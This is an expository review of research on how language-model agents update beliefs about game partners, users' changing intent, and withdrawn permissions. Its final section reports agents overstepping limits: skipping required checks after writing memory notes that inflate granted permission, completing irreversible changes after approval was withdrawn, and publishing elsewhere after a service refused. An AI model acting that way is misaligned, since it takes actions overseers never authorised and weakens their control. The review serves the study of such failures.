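In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues tested whether agents would cooperate again after losing the record of their opponent's defections. Each agent, running on one of four models from OpenAI and Google, played 20 rounds. At round 14, the researchers deleted the opponent's defections from the history, cut the history to the last three or seven rounds, or left it alone. Cooperation did not return under any of these conditions, and fell from 25.6 per cent of moves before round 14 to 20.1 per cent afterwards. The researchers conclude that the agents had become anchored in defection.

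However, the opponent always defected. Cooperating would have earned nothing, so an agent that kept defecting was right to, whatever its reasons. Cutting the history to the last three or seven rounds changed the evidence little, because the opponent had defected in all of those rounds too. Cooperation fell by 5.4 percentage points even when the researchers erased nothing.

Half of the agents never saw any history, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance:

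| Change in cooperation after round 14, in percentage points | Nothing erased | Defections erased |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that saw the history | −10.0 | −4.2 |
| Agents that never saw it | −0.7 | −6.0 |

Among agents that saw the history, erasing the defections seems to have made the fall almost 6 points smaller, as one would expect if the agents were not anchored. But the figures also differ by more than 5 points among agents that had no history to erase, so neither difference means much.

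Half of the agents wrote reflections on the game, and these stayed in the prompt after the deletion. An agent could lose the record of the defections but still read its own conclusion that the opponent was hostile. With the deletion, cooperation fell by 9.3 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 0.8 among those that did not. Much of this gap existed without any deletion, when cooperation fell by 7.8 and 2.9 points, so it is weaker evidence of agents anchoring on their own words than it first appears. In *BayesBench*, larger models revised their guesses about a user even though they could still see their earlier guesses.

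A better experiment would have the opponent start cooperating at round 14. If agents with an erased record then returned to cooperation sooner than agents with a full record, that would show that the old evidence delays the return. Running the experiment with and without the reflections would show how much the reflections contribute.

### Whether later moves count for less

If a partner's type cannot change, a given move should shift the log odds between two types by the same amount whenever it occurs. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested whether models follow this rule. They told three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, that their opponent was one of two types with known strategies. After each round, the researchers estimated the model's belief with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict the opponent's type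 from the model's internal activations.

Llama's beliefs moved by about the right amount in early rounds but by too little later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value.

Anchoring would produce this pattern, but so would a hazard rate, because it limits how certain an agent can become. One unexpected defection still cuts the odds at least eightfold for the agent with a hazard rate in the earlier example, but would cut them by less for an anchored agent. An average over expected and unexpected moves can't distinguish the two explanations.

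Sobotka and colleagues also found that in round 15, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to read from Llama's internal numbers, and the middle ones were the hardest. They warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and the end and defecting in between. But a move that is easy to read may still have little influence on the forecast, and in the coin and die studies, small models gave old observations too little weight.

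### Making the agent check its expectations

Agents can also hold on to a belief that the latest observation plainly contradicts. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied embodied agents, which carry out physical tasks. These agents worked in simulated homes and laboratories that they perceived through text. One agent saw a knife on a table and kept searching for a knife.

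Wang and colleagues collected 100 cases in which an agent had ignored what it had just observed. In each case, they asked the model a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact at three points. Before the previous action, the model didn't strongly favour either answer. After the action, but before seeing the result, it strongly favoured the wrong one. Seeing the result weakened that preference slightly, but the model still favoured the wrong answer. The researchers call this belief inertia. It resembles anchoring, except that the agent holds on to its own prediction rather than to earlier evidence. Because the researchers selected only cases in which agents had ignored an observation, the results don't show how common the problem is.

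With a description of the true situation added to the prompt, the agents answered correctly and completed more tasks. They could evidently act on the right belief once they had it.

Their remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, adds three steps before each action:

1. The agent writes down what it expects its previous action to have achieved.
2. It compares this with what it observes and notes any mismatch.
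3. It rewrites its description of the situation, and uses that description instead of the full history to choose the next action.

Success rates rose by an average of 6.8 percentage points on the kinds of task the agents had trained on and by 9.2 points on unfamiliar ones. The average gain was 3.3 points when the researchers changed only the prompt and 10.4 points when they trained small models to follow the steps. Extra thinking time does not seem to explain the gains. In one comparison, an agent that reflected several times before acting used more text than the new method but succeeded less often, in 46.3 per cent of tasks compared with 49.8 per cent.

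Wang and colleagues tested beliefs about objects, and beliefs about partners would be harder to update. Seeing a knife on the table shows where the knife is, but one unexpected defection may be a slip, so the second step would have to weigh each mismatch by Bayes' rule. Replacing the history with a summary is also riskier with partners, because the agent may need to reinterpret an old defection in light of later ones, and it can't if the summary left the old one out.

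### Good estimates that the agent does not use

Correcting a belief helps only if the agent acts on it. Sobotka and colleagues tested this in games where the opponent chose between two actions with fixed probabilities that the model had to infer. They used a probe to estimate these probabilities from the model's activations just before it acted, then calculated how much the model would have earned by choosing the best reply to that estimate.

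The best reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. Llama's play achieved 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice. Best replies to its decoded estimate would have achieved 96 per cent of the remaining improvement.

This doesn't prove that Llama held the belief and failed to use it. For this quantity, a similar formula given only the game information in the prompt did almost as well, so the probe may have done little more than count past moves. But the researchers also asked the models for their own estimates, and best replies to those would have earned more too. The probe can't explain that result, because the model stated the information itself.

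The models chose poorly partly because of how the actions were labelled. When the best reply was A, they often chose it with probability above 90 per cent, but they were much less reliable when it was B. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models still preferred whichever action was labelled A. A model with this preference could appear to adapt at once when its partner's change made A the better choice, but appear not to adapt when the change favoured B.

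Sobotka and colleagues also directly altered the models' internal numbers to represent a different opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt affected their choices much more but did not consistently raise their payoffs. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, mostly acted well on its beliefs when it had two actions, but the gap between belief and action returned when it had three.

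### Correct answers and unchanged contributions

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in five commercial models, using a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds every player puts 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep their remaining units. If not, a disaster wipes out everyone's remaining units with a known probability.

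A player who contributes 2 units in every round of a successful group keeps 20 for certain. A player who contributes nothing in a group that fails keeps 40 if no disaster strikes and nothing if one does. That averages 36 units when the risk of disaster is 10 per cent and 4 when it is 90 per cent. The first outcome is better on average when the risk is above 50 per cent.

The researchers had six copies of each model play together. In separate calls, they asked one of the six which of these two outcomes paid more on average. They kept the answers out of the game.

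| | Said contributing nothing pays more, at 10% risk | The same, at 90% risk | Units contributed at 10% risk | Units contributed at 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 20.2 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 3% | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 93% | 7% | 20.0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 100% | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77% | 67% | 32.8 | 34.4 |

The first three models reversed their answers almost completely, but their contributions changed by little more than one unit. Only these three judged correctly and yet barely changed their behaviour. Qwen gave the same answer at every level of risk, so it may not have understood the comparison.

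Huynh and colleagues point out that the three models could have been cautious, since a player who strongly dislikes risk might prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 per cent chance of 40. But caution can't explain why every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about as much as usual when the risk was zero and contributing only cost them money.

The original prompt did not state a goal. When the researchers added that only the player's own cash mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell from 20.9 units to 0.3 and Gemini's from 20.0 to 1.4. Most of the puzzling behaviour at zero risk seems to have come from the unclear goal. But even with the goal stated, both models contributed about 20 units whether the risk was 10 or 90 per cent. Only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted strongly, from 7.7 units at the lower risk to 20.1 at the higher.

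The models responded more to their partners than to the risk. In other games, one model played with five scripted partners who always contributed 0, 2 or 4. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in its contributions, and the level of risk explained at most 5 per cent.

Some models kept contributing after their partners had made the group's target impossible to reach. For example, if five partners contribute nothing and the model contributes 2 units a round, the pool holds 12 units after six rounds. The group can then add at most 96 more, so it can't reach the target of 120. Once the target was out of reach, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing, while Qwen contributed another 12.1 units per game and Grok 11.1. It is unclear whether Qwen and Grok failed to detect that the target was out of reach or detected it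 and contributed anyway, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up and the value questions came from different games.

### How to find the cause of a delay

An experimenter can separate an outdated belief from a failure to act on a good one by measuring the belief and the action in every round. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, give a formula for the second problem:

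*belief–action gap = value of the best action under the agent's belief − value of the action it took, under the same belief*

Suppose an agent is stuck in mutual defection with a 70 per cent chance of another round, as in the reasoning-trace games, and believes that its partner either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. Defecting throughout would earn the agent 3.3 points on average. Cooperating once would earn it 7 if the partner plays tit-for-tat, or 2.3 if the partner always defects and the agent then goes back to defecting.

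Suppose the partner really plays tit-for-tat. If the agent gives tit-for-tat a 60 per cent chance, cooperating is worth 5.1 points under its belief, and defecting leaves a gap of 1.8 points. If it gives tit-for-tat only a 10 per cent chance, cooperating is worth 2.8 points. Defecting is then the right choice under its belief, so the gap is zero. The agent still loses 3.7 points compared with the best move against the actual partner, but the whole loss comes from the wrong belief.

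The formula requires a value for each outcome, and the experimenter may assume the wrong values for an agent. Okcu and colleagues instead estimated the values from the choices gpt-oss-20b made as it moved through a maze described in text. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to act at once and 0.27 when it could reason first, even though its position was harder to decode from its internal numbers after reasoning. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the model's use of its information more than the information itself. In three examples, the model correctly reported a wall in its path and then walked into it. However, the estimated values predicted only 45 per cent of the model's moves in new situations, so errors in the estimates may account for part of the gap.

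The following tests don't require access to the model's internal numbers:

| Test after the partner changes | Outdated belief | Failure to act on a good belief |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a forecast of the partner's next move | The agent predicts the old behaviour | It predicts the new behaviour |
| Work out the best action under that forecast | The agent takes it | It takes a different one |
| Put the correct forecast in the prompt | Its choices improve | They improve little or not at all |
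| State the goal clearly and swap the action labels | Its forecast stays wrong | Its choices may improve |

The experimenter should ask for the agent's forecast in a separate call and keep the answer out of the game, as Huynh and colleagues did. Otherwise the agent may treat its own answer as evidence, or detect a change only because it was asked. The partner's change must also alter the agent's best action, as a switch from tit-for-tat to always defecting does.

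In the hide-and-seek games, supplying the correct belief showed that GPT-5.4 had more trouble forming that belief than acting on it. One agent can have both problems, as the model facing tit-for-tat did. Singh and colleagues collected no forecasts, so the recovery time they reported after a mid-game switch could include a delay in forming the new belief, in acting on it, or both.

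## When a person's intent changes

A user who gives an agent instructions is also its partner, and the agent has to predict what the user will accept. Unlike the partners in most of the games, users can say that they have changed their mind, so the agent can learn of the change from one clear sentence rather than from several defections, as in the earlier examples. But users also drop requests without replacing them, move on to another task, or start wanting something else without saying so.

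### One dialogue with four kinds of change

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a lively Italian restaurant in Manhattan for Friday evening, with parking nearby. Over the next few messages the user changes the area, drops the parking requirement and asks for a booking. A month later the user mentions being up all night with a new baby and asks for somewhere to eat on Saturday.

| Kind of change | What the user writes | What the agent should now assume | Evidence |
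|---|---|---|---|
| Stated change | "Brooklyn, not Manhattan" | Brooklyn replaces Manhattan and the rest stands | Names the old value and the new one |
| Withdrawn request | "Forget the parking" | Parking no longer matters | Names the old requirement, with nothing to replace it |
| Change of task | "Book the second one for six" | The task is now a booking, still in Brooklyn on Friday | Names the new task but not the details that carry over |
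| Unannounced change | A remark about the baby | The user probably wants an early, quiet dinner | Names neither the old preference nor the new one |

A stated change is by far the strongest evidence. Suppose the agent assumes a 2 per cent chance before each message that the user has changed the area. A user who has changed it says so half the time, and one who hasn't writes "Brooklyn, not Manhattan" by mistake one time in 10,000. After that message the odds in favour of a real change are

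*(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.98 × 0.0001) = 102*

to 1, so the belief lag should be zero.

A withdrawal is just as clear, but the agent may have more to undo. If it ruled out a restaurant for lack of parking, that restaurant is a candidate again. (Withdrawn permission is a separate matter, because it forbids an action instead of removing a wish.)

The remark about the baby is weaker evidence, because most events don't change most preferences. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) asked 160 people to name a new experience they had planned and six of their preferences that it might affect. The participants rated these preferences before the event and two weeks after it. For 17.5 per cent of events, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An average of 2.6 ratings moved that far in those cases, so the chance for any one preference was about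 0.175 × 2.6 ÷ 6, or 8 per cent. An agent that hears of an event should therefore usually keep its old belief, unless the event itself suggests a new preference, as a baby suggests one for early dinners.

### Revisions and changes of task

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe what a user wants at each turn as

*intent = (task, details of the task, details revealed so far, correct answer)*

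They define three kinds of transition:

- In a reveal, the user gives a detail that the agent did not yet have. The intent stays the same and only the agent's knowledge of it grows.
- In a revision, the task and the number of revealed details stay the same, but at least one detail gets a new value.
- In a task switch, the user moves to a different task, and some details carry over.

This model cannot represent a withdrawal, which would reduce the number of details. It also leaves out unannounced changes, since every message states what is new.

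To build their test, Tack and colleagues worked backwards from problems with known answers. The original problem became the user's final request, and a language model invented wrong values and related tasks for the turns before it. A program could then check the final answer automatically. The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved:

| | Maths | Database queries | Research questions | Software fixes |
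|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revisions lowered GPT-5.5's score by at most four points, and slightly raised it on software. With 50 to 200 tasks per column, differences that small mean little. Task switches lowered the score by 11.5 points in maths and 15 in database queries but had little effect elsewhere. On research questions, the largest drop came from reveals, in which the user never changes anything. A model can therefore do badly in a long conversation without being slow to revise.

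Some of the largest effects also have little to do with revision. GPT-5.1's score on software fixes fell from 72 per cent to zero when the dialogue included task switches, but the model had used up its allowed tool calls, mostly on searching the code.

### Replaced values and withdrawn requirements

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents IntentFlux, a benchmark whose simulated users add, replace and delete requirements. The researchers kept a deleted requirement in the benchmark only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

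Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted 627 tasks at three levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, replaced values per dialogue rose on average from 0.95 to 2.24, and withdrawn requirements rose from 0.61 to 2.50. The mean score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.476 to 0.384.

The dialogues also grew from 13 turns to 37, so the researchers checked whether length alone could explain the fall in scores. They gave Qwen3.5-122B the final requirements in the first message and followed them with turns that changed nothing. On a separate set of 125 tasks, it scored 0.734, compared with 0.778 when everything came in one message and 0.469 when the requirements changed along the way. Length alone lowered the score only slightly, except in maths, where the model scored 0.667 in the long dialogues with or without changes. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing requirements,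 because the users who changed them also added new ones bit by bit, and the results for reveals suggest that this can lower scores too.

Zhang and colleagues then tried a remedy called StateForge. After each user message, a second model updates a list of the requirements that still apply. It deletes whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it, such as a restaurant ruled out for lack of parking. The agent receives this list just before the user's latest message. On the 125 tasks, StateForge raised Qwen's mean score from 0.367 to 0.467. Two systems that only compressed the history scored 0.354 and 0.392.

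StateForge's benefit may come more from the reminder than from careful bookkeeping. In a second run, StateForge scored 0.428, while a plain recap with the same number of model calls and the same text budget scored 0.441. A reminder also helped in a test with live tools. Changes during the dialogue lowered the score from 0.697 to 0.594, but the loss disappeared when the simulated user repeated the full final request at the end.

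Agents can also act on a change that the user never made. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that mentioning a change and then rejecting it can derail a task. If the user writes "Should we try Queens? No, stay with Brooklyn" and the agent searches in Queens, this amounts to a false alarm. A model that only gave more weight to recent messages could still make this mistake, because the user mentioned Queens recently.

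### Preferences that change without an announcement

HorizonBench tests whether models can infer a change that the user never states. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice. The user mentions the new job but not the new preference. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversations. For each question, the model has to choose which of five replies suits the user's current preference. When that preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually suits the old preference.

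The best of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8 per cent of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Scores this low are possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, so the wrong options tend to look plausible.

On average, 29.2 per cent of wrong answers matched the earlier preference, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. Li and colleagues treat this as a sign that models fail to update. But the excess depends heavily on which language model wrote the questions. The rate was 38.2 per cent for questions written by o3, but 25.7 and 24.6 per cent for those written by the other two models, about what an even spread would give. Models were also only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences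 than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty had nothing to do with change.

A smaller experiment with newer models gives better evidence. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and removed every conversation irrelevant to the answer. In a third version, they added one sentence in which the user states the new preference.

| Correct answers | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
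|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Neither model did better when given only the relevant conversations, so finding the right passage in a long record was not the main obstacle. With this shorter history, GPT-6 Astra chose the earlier preference in 76 of the 200 cases and Gemini in 47.

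People could usually infer the change. Three annotators read the earlier preference and what the user had written about the event, and in 86.7 per cent of 60 cases a majority picked the intended new value. Their task was easier than the models', because they chose among named values, while the models had to work out which of five replies fitted the user.

Searching the history doesn't solve the problem either, because a conversation about a promotion may never mention how the user likes to receive advice. A standard keyword search retrieved the conversation about the relevant event for 18.5 per cent of questions, while a random selection of the same size included it for 22.1 per cent.

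Some unannounced changes do no harm if the agent misses them. In a shopping task in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a simulated customer drops two requirements without telling the agent, and the benchmark scores the purchase against the remaining ones. Any product that meets the original list also meets the shortened one, so an agent that never learned of the change could still succeed.

### An old preference close to the question

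Even after a user clearly states a change, the old value stays in the record and can influence later answers. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used 600 pairs of dialogues to measure the effect of the old value's position. In each dialogue, the user changed a preference and later remarked that an old value was "no longer current". Both dialogues in a pair contained the same messages, but the remark came 20 to 32 messages before the question in one and 2 to 8 messages before it in the other.

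Moving the remark closer raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that gave an old value from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent and lowered the share that were correct from 58.8 to 46.7 per cent. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either version and answered at least 96 per cent of the questions correctly.

The wording of the remark mattered too. In an earlier version, the user mentioned the old value again without calling it out of date. When the mention came near the question, Qwen gave an old value 84.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 19 per cent. Some of these answers were arguably reasonable, since a user who says again that visual material works best may have changed back. When the user marked the old value as out of date, the rates fell to 25.5 per cent for Qwen and zero for GPT-4o.

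A transformer can choose an old value even if it has stored the new one, because the two compete for attention. The share of attention that goes to the current value, out of all the values the user has given, is

*e^(score of the current value) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the current value and all the old ones*

If one current value and four old ones have equal scores, the current one gets a fifth of the weight. Its score would have to be ln 4, or 1.39, higher than the others to match the four old values combined. Guo and colleagues derive this for a simplified one-layer network, but it fits what they saw in larger ones. After 256 replaced values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 cases, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly.

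Their results also suggest that HorizonBench, as a multiple-choice test, may understate how often a model would fall back on an old preference in ordinary conversation. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate whether it wrote its own answers or picked from a list. But 82.1 per cent of its wrong written answers gave an old preference, compared with 29.4 per cent of its wrong choices from a list.

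### Knowing the old state and knowing that it changed

A model might recall what someone used to believe more reliably than it detects that the belief has changed. Two benchmarks test both abilities and seem to produce opposite results.

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents *DynToM*, a benchmark of stories that follow two characters through five connected scenes. GPT-4o correctly answered 80.9 per cent of questions about a character's belief in one scene, but only 44.5 per cent of questions about how or why a belief changed. People scored 83.8 and 77.6 per cent, respectively.

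Questions about change are harder partly because they combine several facts. If GPT-4o judged each scene independently, it would get two beliefs right about 65 per cent of the time (0.809 × 0.809), which explains only part of the gap. Xiao and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o answered a question about change wrongly, it had usually misread at least one of the underlying states as well. It had identified all of them correctly in only about a fifth to a quarter of these cases.

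In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested six models on conversations in which a speaker changes their mind at least once. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| What did the speaker think before the change? | 27.7% |
| What does the speaker think now? | 63.9% |
| When did the speaker's view change? | 67.5% |

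The models were best at spotting the change and worst at recalling the state before it. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 12.1 per cent of questions about the earlier state correctly, well below chance. This suggests it often gave the speaker's current view instead.

The conversations made the change easy to spot because speakers signalled it with phrases such as "Actually" or "I just realized". DynToM tests more than detection, since its largest group of questions is about causes. The better conclusion is therefore that models detect a clearly announced change but lose track of what came before it. This evidence comes from small or older models, including GPT-4o mini and several versions of Llama.

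Forgetting the old state does harm only when the user withdraws the change. If the user in the restaurant example writes "let's go back to the first area", the agent needs to remember that the first area was Manhattan.

### Slow revision or failed retrieval

An agent that revises slowly has not yet concluded that the user wants something new. When asked for the user's current intent, it gives the old one, but its answers should improve as further messages support the change. When retrieval fails, the agent has registered the change but uses the old intent in a later answer, so it may be right immediately after the change and wrong later.

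Qwen's errors about a user's preferences are mostly failures to retrieve information the model still holds. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the user's current preference from a model's activations. When Qwen2.5-7B wrongly gave an old preference, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 82.2 per cent. With shuffled labels it was below 7 per cent, so the information was in the model.

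A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Guo and colleagues also intervened directly. When they shifted Llama's attention from the old values to the current one, 395 of its 467 old-value answers became correct. Their program had to be given the correct value in advance, so this is more a diagnosis than a remedy. In a very small model, Pythia-160M, they corrected the network's encoding of the update. This fixed 92.8 per cent of errors when the question came immediately afterwards but only 8.7 per cent when the rest of the conversation came first, a pattern that slow revision would not produce.

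Stated revisions cause larger models little trouble of either kind. Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to describe the user's current intent after each turn of the maths dialogues. It was right 98 per cent of the time with one revision and 96 per cent with two. It was right 89 per cent of the time with one task switch and 82 per cent with two, so after task switches it sometimes did misunderstand what the user wanted.

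Those errors still don't look like slow revision. Four models did better when they had to answer immediately after a switch than when the user first added or revised details. An agent that was slow to accept the new task should have improved with the extra turns. More likely, the models accepted the new task but had trouble combining it with details from before and after the switch. Reminding GPT-5.5 of the full current intent raised its score on database queries with task switches from 65 to 75 per cent, compared with the 80 per cent it reached with a single message.

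In IntentFlux, even perfect knowledge of the user's intent would recover less than half of the score lost when that intent changes. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 with a single message but 0.367 in the changing dialogues. When Zhang and colleagues added the correct final list of requirements to the dialogue, it scored 0.549, which recovers 44 per cent of the difference. The rest of the loss occurred even with the right list in the prompt, so it is closer to the belief–action gap of the previous section. Zhang and colleagues also found that agents often dropped a withdrawn requirement correctly but still failed the task. Others put a new value in the wrong place when calling a tool.

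The newest models can also fail because working out the current state takes many steps. Guo and colleagues gave models logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between storage slots, in which each step depended on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state correctly, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the current state directly. Models had few problems in the same study when changes were simpler. Four reasoning models planned bookings and meetings under rules that included explicit withdrawals, and each made the best choice in 88 to 95 of 96 cases.

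Models most plausibly fail to revise when a change is unannounced. In 109 of the 200 HorizonBench cases, the event was the only sign that the preference had changed. GPT-6 Astra answered 20.2 per cent of these correctly, and Gemini 4 Argon 51.4 per cent. In the other 91, a later conversation also reflected the new preference, and accuracy was 35.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.9 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Slow revision would explain the higher accuracy with further evidence, although the two groups contain different questions. It can't fully explain GPT-6 Astra's errors, because the model still got about half of the 200 questions wrong after the user had stated the new preference outright.

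An agent could also ask the user a short question after a major event. The answer might help considerably, since one sentence stating the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini. But if only about 8 per cent of the preferences connected with an event shift sharply, an agent that asked about each of them would ask unnecessarily about 92 per cent of the time. It would do better to ask only when the event suggests a particular new preference and a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

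## When permission or oversight changes

When a user drops a request for parking, an agent that misses the change wastes some effort. When an overseer withdraws permission, an agent that misses the change may do something that nobody can undo. The argument that slow revision makes agents unsafe has four premises:

1. Agents act on a model of what their overseer permits.
2. Overseers change what they permit, sometimes without notice.
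3. Agents take time to revise their model.
4. What they do in the meantime can be harmful or irreversible.

Much of the evidence for these premises shows that agents hold wrong beliefs about permission, but not how long they take to correct them.

### Guessing what is permitted

Overseers rarely list everything an agent may do, so the agent has to generalise from instructions and earlier approvals. Some systems are designed to do this. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes learning from a few contexts which data a user would let an agent share, then predicting the user's answer in new ones.

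Other agents generalise without being designed to, and can generalise much too far. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers then supplied that note in new sessions with high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in less than 1 per cent of episodes. With one, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81 per cent and Opus in 35 to 58 per cent, depending on the type of task.

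Of 599 such notes, 93 per cent recorded more permission than the user had given. An exact transcript of the chore also raised the rates, to between 10 and 60 per cent, so careless note-taking was only part of the problem.

The user in this experiment never withdrew permission, so the experiment shows that agents act on a model of permission, not that they are slow to revise it. That model doesn't matter when software can check and enforce the rule. If a database rejects every unauthorised deletion, an agent with the wrong beliefs just gets an error message. But an instruction like "ask me before doing anything expensive" works only if the agent interprets it correctly.

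### Overseers whose standards shift

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved 30.1 per cent of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8 per cent in the second, when they also wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone. But the agents received updates during those months. If their code improved, reviewers could have approved more of it without lowering their standards, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure its quality.

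An agent could hardly detect a shift this small from one reviewer's decisions. With one false alarm per 1,000 reviews, a CUSUM that knew both approval rates would need about 160 reviews on average. The typical reviewer in the study gave 17. (The estimate uses a finer approximation than ln γ ÷ *D*, which is too rough for such a small shift.)

Replacing an overseer can change the standard more abruptly. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), a new reviewer scored the same batches of an AI agent's work 0.79 standard deviations lower than an established colleague, but flagged fewer critical failures. AI overseers also change when their developers update them. In one small comparison in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 put the median research paper at the 55th percentile, and Opus 5.5 put it at the 45th.

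These are all changes in how strictly someone judges work. Organisations usually announce formal prohibitions, so unannounced change is easier to demonstrate for an overseer's standards than for explicit permissions. However, *Hedwig* (2026) points out that developers may also want more or less control over an agent as they gain trust in it or see it make mistakes.

### Approval withdrawn during a task

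In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested what agents do when they lose permission while they work. The main experiment had 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a record or service. Agents were prompted to make the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. An agent would read the approval, prepare the change and then carry it out. After the agent's first attempt to prepare or make the change, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered a condition, such as the version of the record the approval applied to.

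In one version, the agent received no signal. In another, it received a factual notice with the result of the preparation. In a third, it received no notice but could use a status tool at any time. Each model had 36 runs per version, and nothing blocked an unauthorised change. The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without valid permission.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it checked the status |
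|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |

(Fable's provider refused some requests, so its figures cover only the runs it answered.)

GPT-5.6 Sol almost always checked for a change, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. The drop was much smaller for models that checked less. Sonnet and GPT did about equally well when they were notified of a change, so they differed mainly in whether they looked for one themselves.

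The high numbers in the "no signal" column are only partly evidence of slow revision, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it by reading the record again. GPT still completed 8 of these 14 runs without permission, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered.

Checking also depended on the setting. In a second experiment, GPT, Sonnet and Fable fixed software bugs and published the result. Santos-Grueiro silently withdrew permission to publish after the agent had read it. In 12 runs, the release service itself checked permission. No agent in these runs used the status command named in the instructions before trying to publish, and the service refused each time. In 11 of these runs, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a test environment for which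 it had separate permission. In 12 other runs, the service checked only that the code was the right version, and every unauthorised release went out.

Neither experiment measures how many steps an agent takes to notice a change, so they support the premise about lag only indirectly. Each service task also ran only once per condition.

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) paused coding agents partway through a task and resumed them twice from the same saved state, once with a change and once without. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67 per cent of the unchanged continuations and 25 per cent of the changed ones. When the change was to a tool, a session or an authorisation, none of the 17 systems ever succeeded in both continuations. These failures don't necessarily show that agents can't handle revised permissions, because an agent had to pass every check, including preserving unrelated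 parts of the session. It could follow the new authorisation correctly and still fail.

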